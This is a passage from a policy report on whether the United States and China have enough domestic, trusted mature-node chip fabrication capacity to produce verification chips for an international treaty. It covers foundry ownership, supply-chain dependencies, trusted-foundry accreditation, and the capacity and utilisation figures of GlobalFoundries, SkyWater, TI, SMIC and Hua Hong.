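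**Other tools.** American, Japanese and Dutch companies also lead in machines that deposit films, etch them, implant atoms and inspect the results, although Chinese tools made up about 35% of those installed in China's fabs in 2025 (Wang, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, 2026). The United States has 47% of the world equipment market (Evertiq, *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks*, 2025), but Silverado found that only 9% of China's equipment imports came from there in 2025. Export controls explain part of the gap. American companies also build many of their machines in Singapore and Malaysia, so trade statistics understate China's dependence on American suppliers.

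**Spare parts and service** come mainly from the company that made the tool. ASML fills more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours, from stocks kept near its customers, according to ASML's *Customer support*. Its engineers also work inside customers' fabs, including Chinese ones, and would have to leave if service were banned, according to TrendForce in 2024. Second-hand dealers and independent repair firms are an alternative for older 200mm tools, some of which the original makers no longer support.

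**Wafers.** Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of the world's silicon wafers. Taiwan's GlobalWafers, Germany's Siltronic and South Korea's SK Siltron make most of the rest, and China has a growing wafer industry.

**Photoresist.** Japanese companies dominate production of the light-sensitive coatings used with deep-ultraviolet light, though the United States and South Korea have smaller producers. A fab that switches brands has to readjust and retest the exposure of each layer.

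**Gases.** A plant beside the fab can separate nitrogen, oxygen and argon from air. Other gases come from further away. Neon for the lithography lasers came largely from Ukraine and Russia until 2022, and China is now a major source. Helium comes mostly from the United States and Qatar. The special gases for etching and deposition come mostly from Japan, South Korea, the United States and western Europe.

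Many chipmakers make their own masks, and the main independent producers are American and Japanese. The blank quartz plates come mostly from Japan, and the machines that write patterns on them come from Japan, Sweden and Austria. A chip design needs so few masks that a state could order the blanks well in advance.

Evertiq puts the American share of design software and reusable circuit designs at 68%. The three main software suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but largely American. A state that loses access to the software after finishing a chip's design can continue production but would struggle to correct an error in the design.

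Companies in Taiwan, China, Malaysia and South Korea do much of the chip packaging. Packaging tools are a separate dependency. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* found that companies headquartered in Singapore had 98% of the market for integrated assembly tools.

### Can any state make every input?

Outside China, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands are the strongest candidates for grade 4. In this table, "partly" means that a country has some production but relies on imports or foreign-owned plants for an important share.

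| Input | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | no | yes | yes, with foreign optics and lasers |
| Other tools | yes | yes | partly |
| Spare parts and service | partly | yes | partly |
| Wafers | partly | yes | no |
| Photoresist | partly | yes | no |
| Gases | partly | partly | partly |
| Masks | yes, on imported blanks | yes | no |
| Design software | yes | partly | no |
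| Packaging | partly | yes | partly |

The United States is not independent in lithography because it has had no maker of complete machines for these nodes since ASML bought Silicon Valley Group in 2001. A fab that used only American etching and deposition tools would still need a Dutch or Japanese machine to print every fine layer.

The Netherlands has the opposite problem. It has the world's leading lithography company, ASML, but few of the other inputs. ASML's machines are also only partly Dutch. Their light sources come from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought, and American engineers also develop the software that prepares mask patterns, according to SemiAnalysis' *The gaps in the new China lithography*. The lenses come from Zeiss in Germany. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers in all, according to LightSource's *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*. The Netherlands would therefore fail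 grade 4 on lithography as well if the test included major components.

Japan comes closest to independence. Nikon and Canon make lithography machines and their lenses, and Japan's Gigaphoton makes suitable lasers. Japan's main gaps are helium, which it imports, and design software, for which its engineers rely largely on American products. Engineers have used open-source software to design working chips at 130nm, so the software gap may be manageable for a simple chip on an old process.

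No single state makes every input, but a group of allies could come much closer. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea together dominate most stages of the supply chain. Such a group would satisfy a relying party willing to trust allies with its supplies, though each ally could still withhold its part.

### How long a fab lasts without foreign support

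Nobody seems to have publicly measured how long a fab keeps running after a complete cut-off, so an estimate has to rest on indirect evidence. One precedent is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip company that lost its American suppliers in October 2018. The *Financial Times* reported the following January that the company would stop production in March, about five months after the cut-off. Fujian Jinhua was only starting up, and an established fab would probably have had larger stocks and more experienced staff.

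Chinese fabs under partial restrictions have lasted much longer. They have upgraded older ASML machines with grey-market components and reverse engineering, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. But these fabs could still buy most other supplies abroad, so their experience is closer to an upper limit on how long a fab could last under tighter restrictions.

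Materials would usually run out before machines wore out. Fabs commonly hold a few weeks' to a few months' supply of wafers, photoresist and special gases. Photoresist also spoils, typically after six months to a year, which limits how much a fab can usefully store.

Machines would fail more gradually. If each lithography machine needs an irreplaceable foreign part once a year on average, and failures are random, the share still working after *t* months would be e^(−t/12), or 78% after three months, 61% after six and 37% after a year. Engineers could keep more machines working by taking parts from broken ones, but losing the supplier's help with calibration would reduce the number.

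This suggests that a fab could run at full output for one to three months and at a falling rate for perhaps six to twelve months. Either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A fab with domestic materials and a good supply of second-hand parts might keep running for years.

A verification order would need only a fraction of a large fab's output. An average mature-logic fab that cut back from 47,000 wafers a month to 3,000 would need about 6% of its machines. In the simple model above, it would still have that many after 33 months. A stock of materials that lasts two months at the normal rate would cover 94,000 wafers, almost five times the order, if the fab used the photoresist before it spoiled.

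A fab built to make 3,000 wafers a month has much less redundancy. It may own one or two lithography machines and a single tool for some other steps, so one failed part could stop the whole line. A fab this small would be the easiest for inspectors to oversee, but also the easiest to shut down by withholding parts. A state that depends on one would do well to finish and store its chips, with spares, before a dispute begins.

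## Assessing the United States

The United States has plenty of capacity for an order of verification chips. The OECD's figure for its mature logic capacity is somewhat under 1.24 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month. Even if the country could make only half that many, an order of 19,000 wafers would take up only about 3% of one month's capacity. Finding a suitable fab is harder, because integrated device manufacturers hold most of the capacity, foreign companies own several of the largest plants, and the American foundries that sell to outsiders offer little between 65nm and 28nm.

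### Two foundries and one very large manufacturer

GlobalFoundries and SkyWater make mature-node logic chips for outside customers. Texas Instruments runs several large fabs but uses them to make its own products. The wafer counts below are rough estimates of capacity.

| Fab | Wafer size | Logic nodes | Wafers a month | Sells capacity to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, Malta, New York | 300mm | 12nm and 22nm, some 45nm | 28,000 | yes |
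| GlobalFoundries, near Burlington, Vermont | 200mm | 90–180nm | 45,000 | yes |
| SkyWater, Bloomington, Minnesota | 200mm | 90nm and 130nm | 10,000 | yes |
| SkyWater, Austin, Texas | 200mm | 65–130nm | 33,000 | yes, but Infineon uses much of it |
| Texas Instruments, Dallas area and Sherman, Texas | mostly 300mm | 28–130nm and older | tens of thousands per large fab | no |
| Texas Instruments, Lehi, Utah | 300mm | 45nm and 65nm | tens of thousands | no |

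The processor company AMD spun off its factories as GlobalFoundries in 2009, with money from Abu Dhabi. The Malta fab opened in 2011 and employs about 2,500 people, and GlobalFoundries has invested more than $16 billion in it. The estimate of 28,000 wafers a month comes from an earlier plan to triple the site's capacity to about a million wafers a year. Most of the company's production is abroad. It shipped the equivalent of 619,000 wafers of 300mm in the last quarter of 2025, or about 206,000 a month, and Malta and Burlington together could have supplied about a quarter of that.

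GlobalFoundries also offers some processes that it doesn't run in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC* lists the main fab for each process. Malta has 12nm and shares 22nm with Dresden, while Vermont shares 90nm, 130nm and 180nm with Dresden. The standard 28nm process runs in Dresden and Singapore, and 40nm and 55nm run in Singapore. GlobalFoundries made 28nm chips at Malta in the fab's early years and has since added a 45nm process there for military customers, so it could probably bring 28nm back. But requalifying the process could easily take a year or more.

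A designer could instead use Malta's 22nm process. It is similar to 28nm and also uses flat transistors, so Earl Grey (the OpenTitan security processor in the earlier example) would be about the same size on either. But the 22nm process needs silicon-on-insulator wafers, which have a layer of glass beneath a thin film of silicon. A French company, Soitec, makes most of these wafers.

For a chip at 130nm or 180nm, Burlington is the obvious choice. IBM built the fab, which now mainly makes radio chips for phones. The 19,000-wafer order would use about two weeks of its capacity, and the 45,000 wafers for Earl Grey at 180nm would use about a month.

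SkyWater's original fab, in Bloomington, is smaller and more specialised. Much of its work is developing processes for customers, including the military. The figure of 21,000 wafers fits this fab well because the earlier estimate of Earl Grey's size at 130nm used SkyWater's own gate density. The order would occupy the entire line for about two months. SkyWater has also published the process design kit for its 130nm process, which anyone can download, including a rival state's engineers.

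In 2025, SkyWater bought a second fab, in Austin, from the German chipmaker Infineon for less than $100 million. The fab can start about 400,000 wafers a year, but much of that capacity is already committed because SkyWater agreed to keep supplying Infineon for several years. With a tenth of the fab's capacity, SkyWater could make the 19,000 wafers in about six months, or make Earl Grey at 65nm in about six weeks. The fab made flash memory for years under previous owners, which could help with the flash that Earl Grey needs.

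The National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016) reports a suggestion from a participant in a workshop for the US Air Force. The participant proposed buying leading-edge chips separately from technology three or four generations old, for which a whole fab would cost a small fraction of its original price. SkyWater's purchase shows that old fabs can sell for that little, although running a fab costs far more over time than buying an old one.

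### Who controls the foundries

Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, holds about 81% of GlobalFoundries, according to the chipmaker's annual report for 2025. A lobbying disclosure filed with the Clerk of the House of Representatives lists two Abu Dhabi entities with 61% and 21%, nearly the same total. Mubadala can nominate directors, and certain decisions need its consent. It also has enough votes to decide who is elected director and whether any merger is approved. The parent company of the GlobalFoundries group is registered in the Cayman Islands, but its head office is in Malta, New York.

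The US government has been acquiring a stake in GlobalFoundries. VermontBiz's *GlobalFoundries launches Quantum Technology Solutions, US to take 1% stake in GF* describes an agreement to give the Commerce Department about 1% of the company, alongside a planned $375 million award for quantum computing hardware. *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%* (Dina, 2026) reports, based on remarks by chief executive Tim Breen, that the government's stake was 3% by October 2026 and that a further agreement will raise it to 7%.

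The government's 7% stake does not threaten Mubadala's control. GlobalFoundries' *Form 6-K* (2026) shows that the company spent $400 million buying back about ten million shares in the first half of the year, leaving about 549 million. If the government's shares are all new and Mubadala has sold none, Mubadala would still own roughly three-quarters of the company.

GlobalFoundries' American fabs reach only grade 1 on a strict reading of the independence scale, but that probably overstates the danger of tampering. The people who know the process recipes work in New York and Vermont, and a shareholder in Abu Dhabi can't use its voting rights to alter a mask. The Defense Department also normally requires a foreign-controlled company that does classified work to legally separate the owner from that work, for example through a subsidiary whose American directors keep the owner from accessing secrets.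 Ownership matters more for chip supply, since a majority shareholder could close a line, sell it or refuse an order. The U.S. government could probably override such a decision in an emergency, but it would be better to settle the question by contract before a treaty depends on it.

SkyWater is a simpler case because its owner is American. IonQ, a quantum computing company based in Maryland, agreed in January 2026 to buy SkyWater for $1.8 billion and completed the purchase on 31 July. According to IonQ's press release, carried in The Quantum Insider's *IonQ Completes Acquisition of SkyWater Technology* (2026), SkyWater continues as a subsidiary and is still the largest foundry that operates only in the United States.

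The purchase raised a question about other customers' access to SkyWater's production lines. SkyWater makes chips for several of IonQ's competitors, as Commissioner Meador noted when the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition authorities, cleared the deal (*Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, 2026). The commission's leaders had disagreed about whether to attach conditions, according to Godoy's *FTC approves IonQ acquisition of SkyWater semiconductor foundry* (2026). SkyWater plans to keep selling to outsiders while giving IonQ dedicated production lines, according to Quantum Computing Report's *IonQ Clears Final Regulatory Hurdle to Complete Acquisition of SkyWater Technology* (2026). A government that wanted two months of the Bloomington line would now compete with IonQ's projects, so it would need a contract that reserved the wafers.

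### Using Texas Instruments' capacity

Texas Instruments, or TI, is the largest maker of analogue chips, which handle continuously varying signals such as voltage and sound. It also makes microcontrollers, small computers on a single chip. TI's capacity counts towards the American total, but outside designers can't book any of it because TI is an integrated device manufacturer.

The obstacle is partly technical. A foundry has process design kits written for outside customers, libraries of ready-made logic gates, licensed memory blocks and engineers who support customers. TI's equivalents serve its own designers and may depend on unwritten knowledge or on licences that cover only TI. Many of its lines also run analogue processes, which use large transistors to handle high voltages and are poorly suited to dense logic. Lehi is the most promising site because it already makes microcontrollers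 on 45nm and 65nm processes.

The quickest way to use TI would be to buy a chip from it. The government could publish a specification, or give TI an open design such as OpenTitan, and pay TI to turn it into a product on a process TI already runs. TI's engineers would do the layout, so nobody would need to write a new design kit. The relying party would have to trust TI's designers as well as its fab, or check their layout against the published design before the masks were made. This may be acceptable to a government that already trusts TI with chips for missiles.

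Forcing TI to act as a foundry would be harder. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has to renew periodically, lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. But its implementing rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't normally supply. A priority order for TI microcontrollers would clearly be covered, though one for 19,000 wafers of somebody else's design might not be. The law also provides for loans, grants and purchase commitments, which the government could use to pay TI to set up a small foundry service. A voluntary deal of this kind seems far more likely to work, because getting a new chip into production requires close cooperation from the fab's engineers.

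### The other American plants

Seven more companies have plants that might help. Two of them, Tower and X-FAB, are foundries with headquarters in Israel and Belgium respectively.

| Company and owner's country | Main US sites | Wafer size | Nodes | Sells capacity to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel (United States) | Arizona, Oregon | 300mm | 22nm and newer | yes |
| Samsung (South Korea) | Austin, Texas | 300mm | 14–65nm | yes |
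| Tower (Israel) | Newport Beach, California; San Antonio, Texas | 200mm | 130nm and older | yes |
| X-FAB (Belgium) | Lubbock, Texas | 150mm | 600nm and older, mostly power chips | yes |
| onsemi (United States) | East Fishkill, New York; Gresham, Oregon | 300mm; 200mm | 40–65nm; 110nm and older | some |
| Microchip (United States) | Gresham, Oregon; Colorado Springs, Colorado | 200mm; 150mm | 130nm and older; 250nm and older | no |
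| NXP (Netherlands) | Austin, Texas; Chandler, Arizona | 200mm | 90nm and older | no |

Samsung's Austin fab can process perhaps 90,000 wafers a month and is the main place in the United States where an outside customer can buy 28nm logic today. A State Department negotiator who wanted a large 28nm chip quickly would probably have to start there. The fab's location might satisfy Cankaya's rule on domestic fabrication, but a South Korean company would hold the process recipes and employ the managers.

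Intel is American, but its manufacturing is too advanced. Intel and the Taiwanese foundry UMC are developing a 12nm process at Intel's fabs in Chandler, Arizona, and they aim for mass production in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. The process's fin-shaped transistors would make the chip harder to inspect without any obvious benefit for a simple checking device.

The onsemi plant in East Fishkill belonged to IBM and then to GlobalFoundries, which completed its sale in 2023. It has experience making logic chips at the nodes that GlobalFoundries and SkyWater lack in the United States. But onsemi bought it mainly to make power chips and image sensors, so the longer the government waits, the less of that logic capability is likely to remain.

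### Trusted-foundry accreditation

The Defense Department has long had much the same problem as a treaty party, because it buys chips from commercial factories and needs to know that nobody has altered them. Its response was the Trusted Foundry Program, which Baker and colleagues thought might already satisfy an American verifier.

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a small agency in California, accredits the suppliers. They must show that they can track chips from start to finish, prevent tampering, protect the design from copying and keep up the supply. Assessors examine who owns the company, which employees have security clearances, who can open the design files, and how the fab stores masks, tracks wafers and destroys rejects. Designers, mask shops, fabs, packagers and test houses each need their own accreditation. The assessors audit procedures but don't take finished chips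 apart to compare them with the design.

Department policy requires military programmes to use accredited suppliers for the design, fabrication and packaging of application-specific chips. Participants told the National Academies that the policy does not cover off-the-shelf components, which make up most of the electronics in critical military systems. This exemption would matter for a treaty because Cankaya's auditing computers might use FPGAs. A custom verification chip would fall under the policy, but a standard FPGA bought from a distributor would not. One participant listed the problems with FPGAs as malicious insertion, weaknesses in how users program them, the difficulty of detecting either, and the number of counterfeits.

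The National Security Agency used to run its own chip factory at Fort Meade, Maryland, but a government line with one customer could not keep pace with the industry. In 2004, the agency and the Defense Department signed a long-term contract with IBM, which had advanced fabs in Vermont and New York and was willing to handle secret designs. The government paid for guaranteed access, and IBM kept the designs separate and assigned staff with security clearances to them. The government later accredited dozens of smaller companies, but the military depended on IBM for the densest chips.

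IBM was losing money on chips and wanted to leave the business, so in 2014 it agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its fabs. The deal closed in 2015, making a company controlled from Abu Dhabi the Pentagon's most important trusted supplier. In 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7nm chips, so it could no longer offer the military the newest technology. When it decided to sell its East Fishkill fab, where it made 45nm chips for the military, it had to move that process to Malta, New York.

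Officials came to doubt the use of accredited fabs partly because it left the government dependent on a single supplier whose plans it didn't control. They also had doubts about the method itself. An accredited fab keeps outsiders away from the chip, but it gives much less protection against an employee who already has access, and cleared insiders have been responsible for some of the worst leaks in American history. By about 2020, senior Pentagon officials were arguing that the department should assume no factory was safe and gather evidence about the chips themselves. This would also let it buy from the best commercial fabs, most of which had no interest in changing how they operated for a customer with about 1% of the market.

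Parts of a chip's design can escape scrutiny even in an accredited fab. According to the National Academies, third parties supply many of the blocks inside a modern chip, such as random number generators, and rarely hand over full documentation. A verification chip would need a good random number generator, since an attacker who could predict its output might forge the chip's signatures. An open design like OpenTitan avoids much of this problem, although each fab still has to supply its own memory blocks and some analogue circuits.

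At the 2016 workshop, defence officials were already looking for alternatives, including split manufacturing, in which one foundry makes the transistors and another adds the wiring, so that the first never sees the complete circuit. Hiding the circuit would help less with a treaty chip, because the parties would probably publish the design. The two plants also need compatible processes and the same wafer size, which rules out, for example, starting a wafer at Samsung in Austin and finishing it at SkyWater's fab in the same city.

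Another idea was to embed a tiny tag in the chip's package to prove where the chip came from. The tag can expose a counterfeit swapped in later, but not a change made in the fab, because the altered chip would carry a genuine tag.

The department has since funded tools for measuring assurance, which check designs, record each manufacturing step and examine samples. It has also funded secure leading-edge production, including up to $3 billion for a "secure enclave" at Intel. This work supplements accreditation, which remains in use. GlobalFoundries has a Defense Department contract worth up to $3.1 billion, and both of its American fabs hold trusted status, according to the Capital Region Chamber's *GlobalFoundries and U.S. Department of Commerce Announce Award Agreement*. SkyWater was accredited when IonQ agreed to buy it, as Converge Digest's *IonQ to Acquire SkyWater, Adding U.S. Foundry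 Control to Quantum Roadmap* (2026) reports.

Accreditation gives the United States a useful starting point for a treaty, because three of the four foundry sites already have, or have recently had, systems for tracking sensitive wafers. It would not reassure China, whose inspectors could not easily enter the secure areas where the chips were made. The Pentagon's own loss of confidence is also relevant to Cankaya's rule. If a government with full access to a domestic fab still wants evidence from the finished chips, domestic fabrication is better seen as one layer of protection than as complete protection.

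### Government and defence fabs

The government also has small production lines of its own, none of which has to please a commercial customer.

Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico makes radiation-resistant chips for nuclear weapons. Its established logic process is at 350nm, and it has worked on a successor at 180nm. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre in Massachusetts funded by the Defense Department, has a 200mm line that can make 90nm logic on silicon-on-insulator wafers, but it mostly builds prototypes. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) has a fab in California that reproduces obsolete chips in small numbers, using processes licensed from companies that have abandoned them. Honeywell, a defence contractor, makes radiation-resistant logic at 150nm in Minnesota.

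These sites don't publish their monthly output, but a few hundred wafers would be typical for lines of this kind. At 300 wafers a month, the 19,000-wafer order would take more than five years, so these sites could not equip every AI accelerator in the world.

They would suit the smaller arrangement that Cankaya describes, in which only a few simple "instructor" processors have to be fully trusted. At the yield assumed earlier, ten wafers would provide about 10,500 chips of 25mm². Lincoln Laboratory could make them in a single batch, in a building where the government already controls access. The chips would need to be simple enough for a 90nm process, but TrustGuard's few thousand lines of code suggest that they could be. A government line also avoids the questions about Mubadala, IonQ and TI's willingness to help. It would be fragile, though, because a research fab may have only one machine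 for a critical step. Its yields would also usually be lower than a commercial fab's.

### What the CHIPS Act has added

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise manufacturing, including at least $2 billion for mature nodes. Most of the money went to leading-edge chips, but two large awards were for mature nodes.

TI won up to $1.6 billion towards two fabs in Sherman, Texas, and a second fab in Lehi, all for chips between 28nm and 130nm. The first Sherman fab began production in December 2025 and is the clearest addition to American mature-node capacity so far. TI has built the shell of the second Sherman fab and plans to install equipment as demand grows. All of this capacity is for TI's own products.

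GlobalFoundries' award was of similar size. The Commerce Department promised up to $1.587 billion to support about $14 billion of investment in New York and Vermont over more than ten years, according to *GlobalFoundries (New York)* by NIST, the government standards institute that runs the subsidy programme. The main project was to be a new fab in Malta, New York. The company had not started building it by the autumn of 2026, when Japan offered to pay for it instead.

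Under a trade deal with Washington, Japan will provide up to $21 billion for two GlobalFoundries fabs at Malta. A company spokesman said the federal subsidy will go to other chip projects (Associated Press, *GlobalFoundries to open 2 new chip plants in New York*, 2026). GlobalFoundries broke ground on the first fab on 16 November 2026 and expects it to open in 2029. It should eventually make about 900,000 wafers of 300mm a year (Design And Reuse, *GlobalFoundries breaks ground on first new semiconductor fab under landmark U.S.-Japan initiative*). That is 75,000 a month, or about 169,000 in 8-inch equivalents, and would almost quadruple Malta's present capacity. The partners will decide on the second fab by the end of 2028, depending on demand.

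A fab on this scale would change what the United States could offer a treaty. The 400mm² guarantee processor in the earlier example would require 208,000 wafers at 28nm, even with good yields. The new fab could make them in less than three months at full output, or in a little over two years using a tenth of its capacity. At present, only Samsung's Austin fab could fill such an order at 28nm in the United States. GlobalFoundries has said the new fab will mainly serve the car, industrial and communications markets, but whether it can make this kind of chip will depend on which processes the company chooses.

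The US government and Japanese interests will jointly own the new fab's building and equipment, while GlobalFoundries, whose majority shareholder is in Abu Dhabi, will run it for a fee for at least 20 years, according to Dina. Washington should have more say there than over an ordinary commercial fab. It would be sensible to include a right to reserve wafers for a treaty in the operating agreement now, before other customers book the capacity. Breen said in October that the whole industry was short of supply.

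Smaller awards have had mixed results. Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota received up to $123 million to expand and become an American-controlled foundry, but it makes power chips and sensors. Microchip was in line for $162 million but put its application on hold when demand fell, and later closed a fab in Arizona. Subsidies for mature chips are vulnerable to falling demand, because a company has little reason to build a fab it expects to leave half empty.

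### Where the United States falls on the independence scale

The United States clearly reaches grade 1 at every node from 28nm to 180nm. It reaches grade 2, control by its own nationals, between 45nm and 180nm through SkyWater, TI and onsemi. Of these, only SkyWater is a foundry in the usual sense, and its densest process is 65nm. At 28nm, grade 2 depends on TI, because Samsung is South Korean and GlobalFoundries has a foreign majority owner. An American negotiator who insisted on domestic control would therefore do best to choose 65nm, 90nm or 130nm.

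Grade 3, the ability to run without foreign supplies and service, depends on the size of the order. The missing items would include:

- parts and service for lithography machines, from the Netherlands and Japan
- machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it, most of which come from Tokyo Electron in Japan
- photoresist and mask blanks, mostly from Japan
- silicon-on-insulator wafers from France, for Malta's 22nm process
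- neon for the lithography lasers, and tungsten, which joins the transistors to the wiring

Ordinary wafers are less of a worry. Japanese and Taiwanese companies make them at plants in the United States, including one that GlobalWafers opened in Sherman in 2025. If their home governments ordered them to stop supplying the United States, the US government could try to keep the plants running with their American staff.

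Burlington would need about two weeks of its normal supplies to make the 19,000 wafers. It could probably finish the order from stock if the masks were ready and the design had passed its tests. SkyWater's Bloomington fab would need two months of supplies and would have less backup equipment. Neither fab has done the supervised run that grade 3 requires. The rating is therefore a reasonable estimate for a small order, but the United States would not meet it for a 208,000-wafer order or for indefinite production.

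Packaging, which Cankaya's rule also covers, could be a tighter limit than wafer production, but the quantity is manageable. If a machine takes four seconds to attach the fine wires to each chip, ten machines could wire 20 million chips in about three months. SkyWater already has a packaging site in Florida, and the government could buy the rest of the equipment before a dispute started.

The United States does not reach grade 4, because it would have to develop its own lithography machines, which would take years. This may be its least urgent weakness, because the countries that supply the machines are allies with little reason to stop an American fab from making treaty chips. China has more reason to do so, and it produces about four-fifths of the world's tungsten and has imposed export controls on it. In its annual report, GlobalFoundries lists restrictions on Chinese minerals among the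 trade disputes that have already affected its supply chain. Tungsten metal keeps indefinitely, so a reserve would be easy to hold. However, fabs use tungsten in the form of a corrosive gas, so the United States would also need a domestic plant to make the gas.

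## Assessing China: its foundries and their expansion

SMIC and Hua Hong, China's two largest mature-node foundries, take outside orders, and their biggest known shareholders are Chinese public bodies. The Chinese government would therefore avoid the US government's main difficulties, which are a foreign majority owner at GlobalFoundries and large manufacturers that don't sell capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC and Hua Hong could together process about 1.75 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month. The 19,000-wafer order would use about 1% of one month's capacity, but both companies' fabs were full, so another customer would probably have to wait.

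### SMIC

Richard Chang, an engineer who had spent two decades at Texas Instruments, founded Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) in Shanghai in 2000. SMIC ranks second in the world by sales among companies that make chips only for others, according to its *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026). The group consists of several fab companies in four cities. The table shows SMIC's approximate stakes, and state funds and local governments hold most of the rest.

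| Fab company | City | Wafer size | Nodes | SMIC's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC Shanghai | Shanghai | mostly 200mm | 90–350nm | 100% |
| SMIC South (SMSC) | Shanghai | 300mm | 14nm and newer | 40% |
| SMIC Oriental (SMOC) | Shanghai (Lingang) | 300mm | 28nm and older | 66% |
| SMIC Beijing | Beijing | 300mm | 55–180nm | 100% |
| SMIC North (SMNC) | Beijing | 300mm | 28–65nm | 51%, with a purchase of the rest planned |
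| SMIC Jingcheng (SMBC) | Beijing | 300mm | 28nm and older | 51% |
| SMIC Shenzhen | Shenzhen | 200mm and 300mm | 28nm and older | 55% |
| SMIC Tianjin | Tianjin | 200mm | 90–350nm | 100% |
| SMIC Tianjin-Xiqing (SMTC) | Tianjin | 300mm | 28–180nm | 100% |

In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC had capacity for 1,116,800 wafers a month in 8-inch equivalents and ran at 97.3% utilisation, according to *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). It sold 3.03 million wafers in the quarter, 21% more than a year earlier. In theory, the unused 2.7% of capacity amounts to about 30,000 wafers a month, enough to fill the 19,000-wafer order in under three weeks.

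SMIC also has room to grow. Tom's Hardware counts four major new 300mm fabs, in Lingang, Shenzhen, Beijing and Tianjin, with a combined target of about 340,000 wafers a month at 28nm and older nodes. At the end of 2020, before any of them opened, SMIC's capacity was about 520,000 8-inch equivalents a month. It has since added about 596,000 8-inch equivalents a month, which equals about 265,000 300mm wafers. Even if all of that growth was at the four new sites, they would have room for about 75,000 more wafers a month.

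At full size, the four sites could make the 208,000 wafers for the large 400mm² guarantee processor in less than three weeks.

### How much of SMIC's capacity is newer than 28nm

SMIC's total includes the lines that make AI and phone processors for Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Tom's Hardware puts SMIC's 7nm-class capacity at about 20,000 300mm wafers a month, or 45,000 in 8-inch equivalents. It also cites a report that SMIC planned to double this capacity in 2026, which would raise the amount to deduct from SMIC's total to 90,000 8-inch equivalents a month.

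The 14nm lines are harder to subtract because SMIC has reported 14nm together with 28nm since 2023. If they can process 15,000 12-inch wafers a month, a guess based on the size of SMIC South in its early years, they account for about another 34,000 8-inch equivalents. SMIC's mature-node capacity is therefore probably between 990,000 and 1,040,000 8-inch equivalents a month. The deduction could be larger if SMIC counts a 7nm wafer as more than one "standard logic" wafer because it takes many more steps to make.

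Much of the rest makes power chips, display drivers, image sensors and memory, but SMIC has several processes that would suit a verification chip. According to its annual report, it has released a new design kit for a low-leakage 28nm process. It is also developing 28nm and 180nm processes with built-in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. The 28nm version uses flash, which Earl Grey needs, but by the end of 2025 SMIC had shown only that the basic memory cells worked. SMIC also makes masks, so a design could stay within one company from layout to finished wafer.

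### Hua Hong and Huali

Hua Hong Semiconductor, which became Hua Hong Grace in 2026, specialises in chips for which small transistors matter less than other features, such as built-in flash memory or tolerance of high voltages. It has long made the small security processors in bank cards and SIM cards. These chips store secret keys and sign messages, so they have much in common with a verification chip.

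| Fab | City | Wafer size | Nodes | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs 1, 2 and 3 | Shanghai | 200mm | 90nm and older | 178,000 |
| Fab 5 (Huali Microelectronics) | Shanghai | 300mm | 40–65nm | 43,000 |
| Fab 7 | Wuxi | 300mm | 55–90nm | 100,000 |
| Fab 9 | Wuxi | 300mm | 40–65nm | 60,000 and rising |

Hua Hong's results for the third quarter of 2026 (华虹宏力 2026) give only a total capacity of 636,000 8-inch equivalents a month, so the capacities in the table are estimates. The estimate for Fab 5 is the difference between Hua Hong's shipments with and without Huali, which was 293,000 8-inch equivalents in the quarter, or about 43,000 wafers of 300mm a month. The estimate for Fab 9 is the total minus the capacities of the other fabs.

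Hua Hong completed its purchase of Huali Microelectronics in September 2026. It bought 97.5% of the company by issuing shares, according to 华虹宏力's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), and now owns all of it. The Shanghai government's state-assets commission controlled both companies before the deal, so the purchase did not add to China's capacity. Hua Hong restated its earlier figures to include Huali, and on that comparable basis capacity grew by 17% in a year, from 543,000 to 636,000.

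The purchase also left out the Huahong Group's most advanced fab, Fab 6 in Shanghai, which makes 28nm and 22nm chips and belongs to a sister company, Huali Integrated Circuit. The listed company's densest process is 40nm. *China specialty foundry Hua Hong Grace rides 40nm low-power process* (Li, 2026) reports that a low-power version of this process is in stable mass production.

Companies controlled by the Shanghai government hold about 33% of Hua Hong Grace, and national and Shanghai chip funds hold another 5%. A clearing company in Hong Kong holds 43% on behalf of investors not named in the filing. The national chip fund and Wuxi's government also hold a little under half of each of the two Wuxi fabs.

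### How a fab can run at more than 100%

Hua Hong reported utilisation of 102.9% for the quarter, and 108.7% a year earlier. SMIC defines utilisation as the number of wafers produced divided by its estimated capacity for the quarter. The estimate depends on assumptions about how many steps a typical wafer needs and how often machines stop for repairs, so a fab can produce more wafers than its estimated capacity.

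A fab's utilisation can exceed 100% if its wafers need fewer exposures than managers expected. Suppose its lithography machines can make 300,000 exposures a month, and managers rate it at 10,000 wafers a month because they expect an average wafer to need 30. If customers then order simpler chips that need only 28, the same machines can process about 10,700 wafers, and utilisation is 107%. Postponing maintenance also raises output for a while. Utilisation can also be overstated if the company adds capacity during the quarter but bases its estimate on the earlier, smaller figure.

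Utilisation above 100% means that a fab has no spare capacity and may be putting off maintenance. Hua Hong's utilisation fell slightly over the year because its capacity grew by 17% and its shipments by only 11.5%. An order of 21,000 wafers for Earl Grey at 130nm would displace about 3% of one month's production at Hua Hong.

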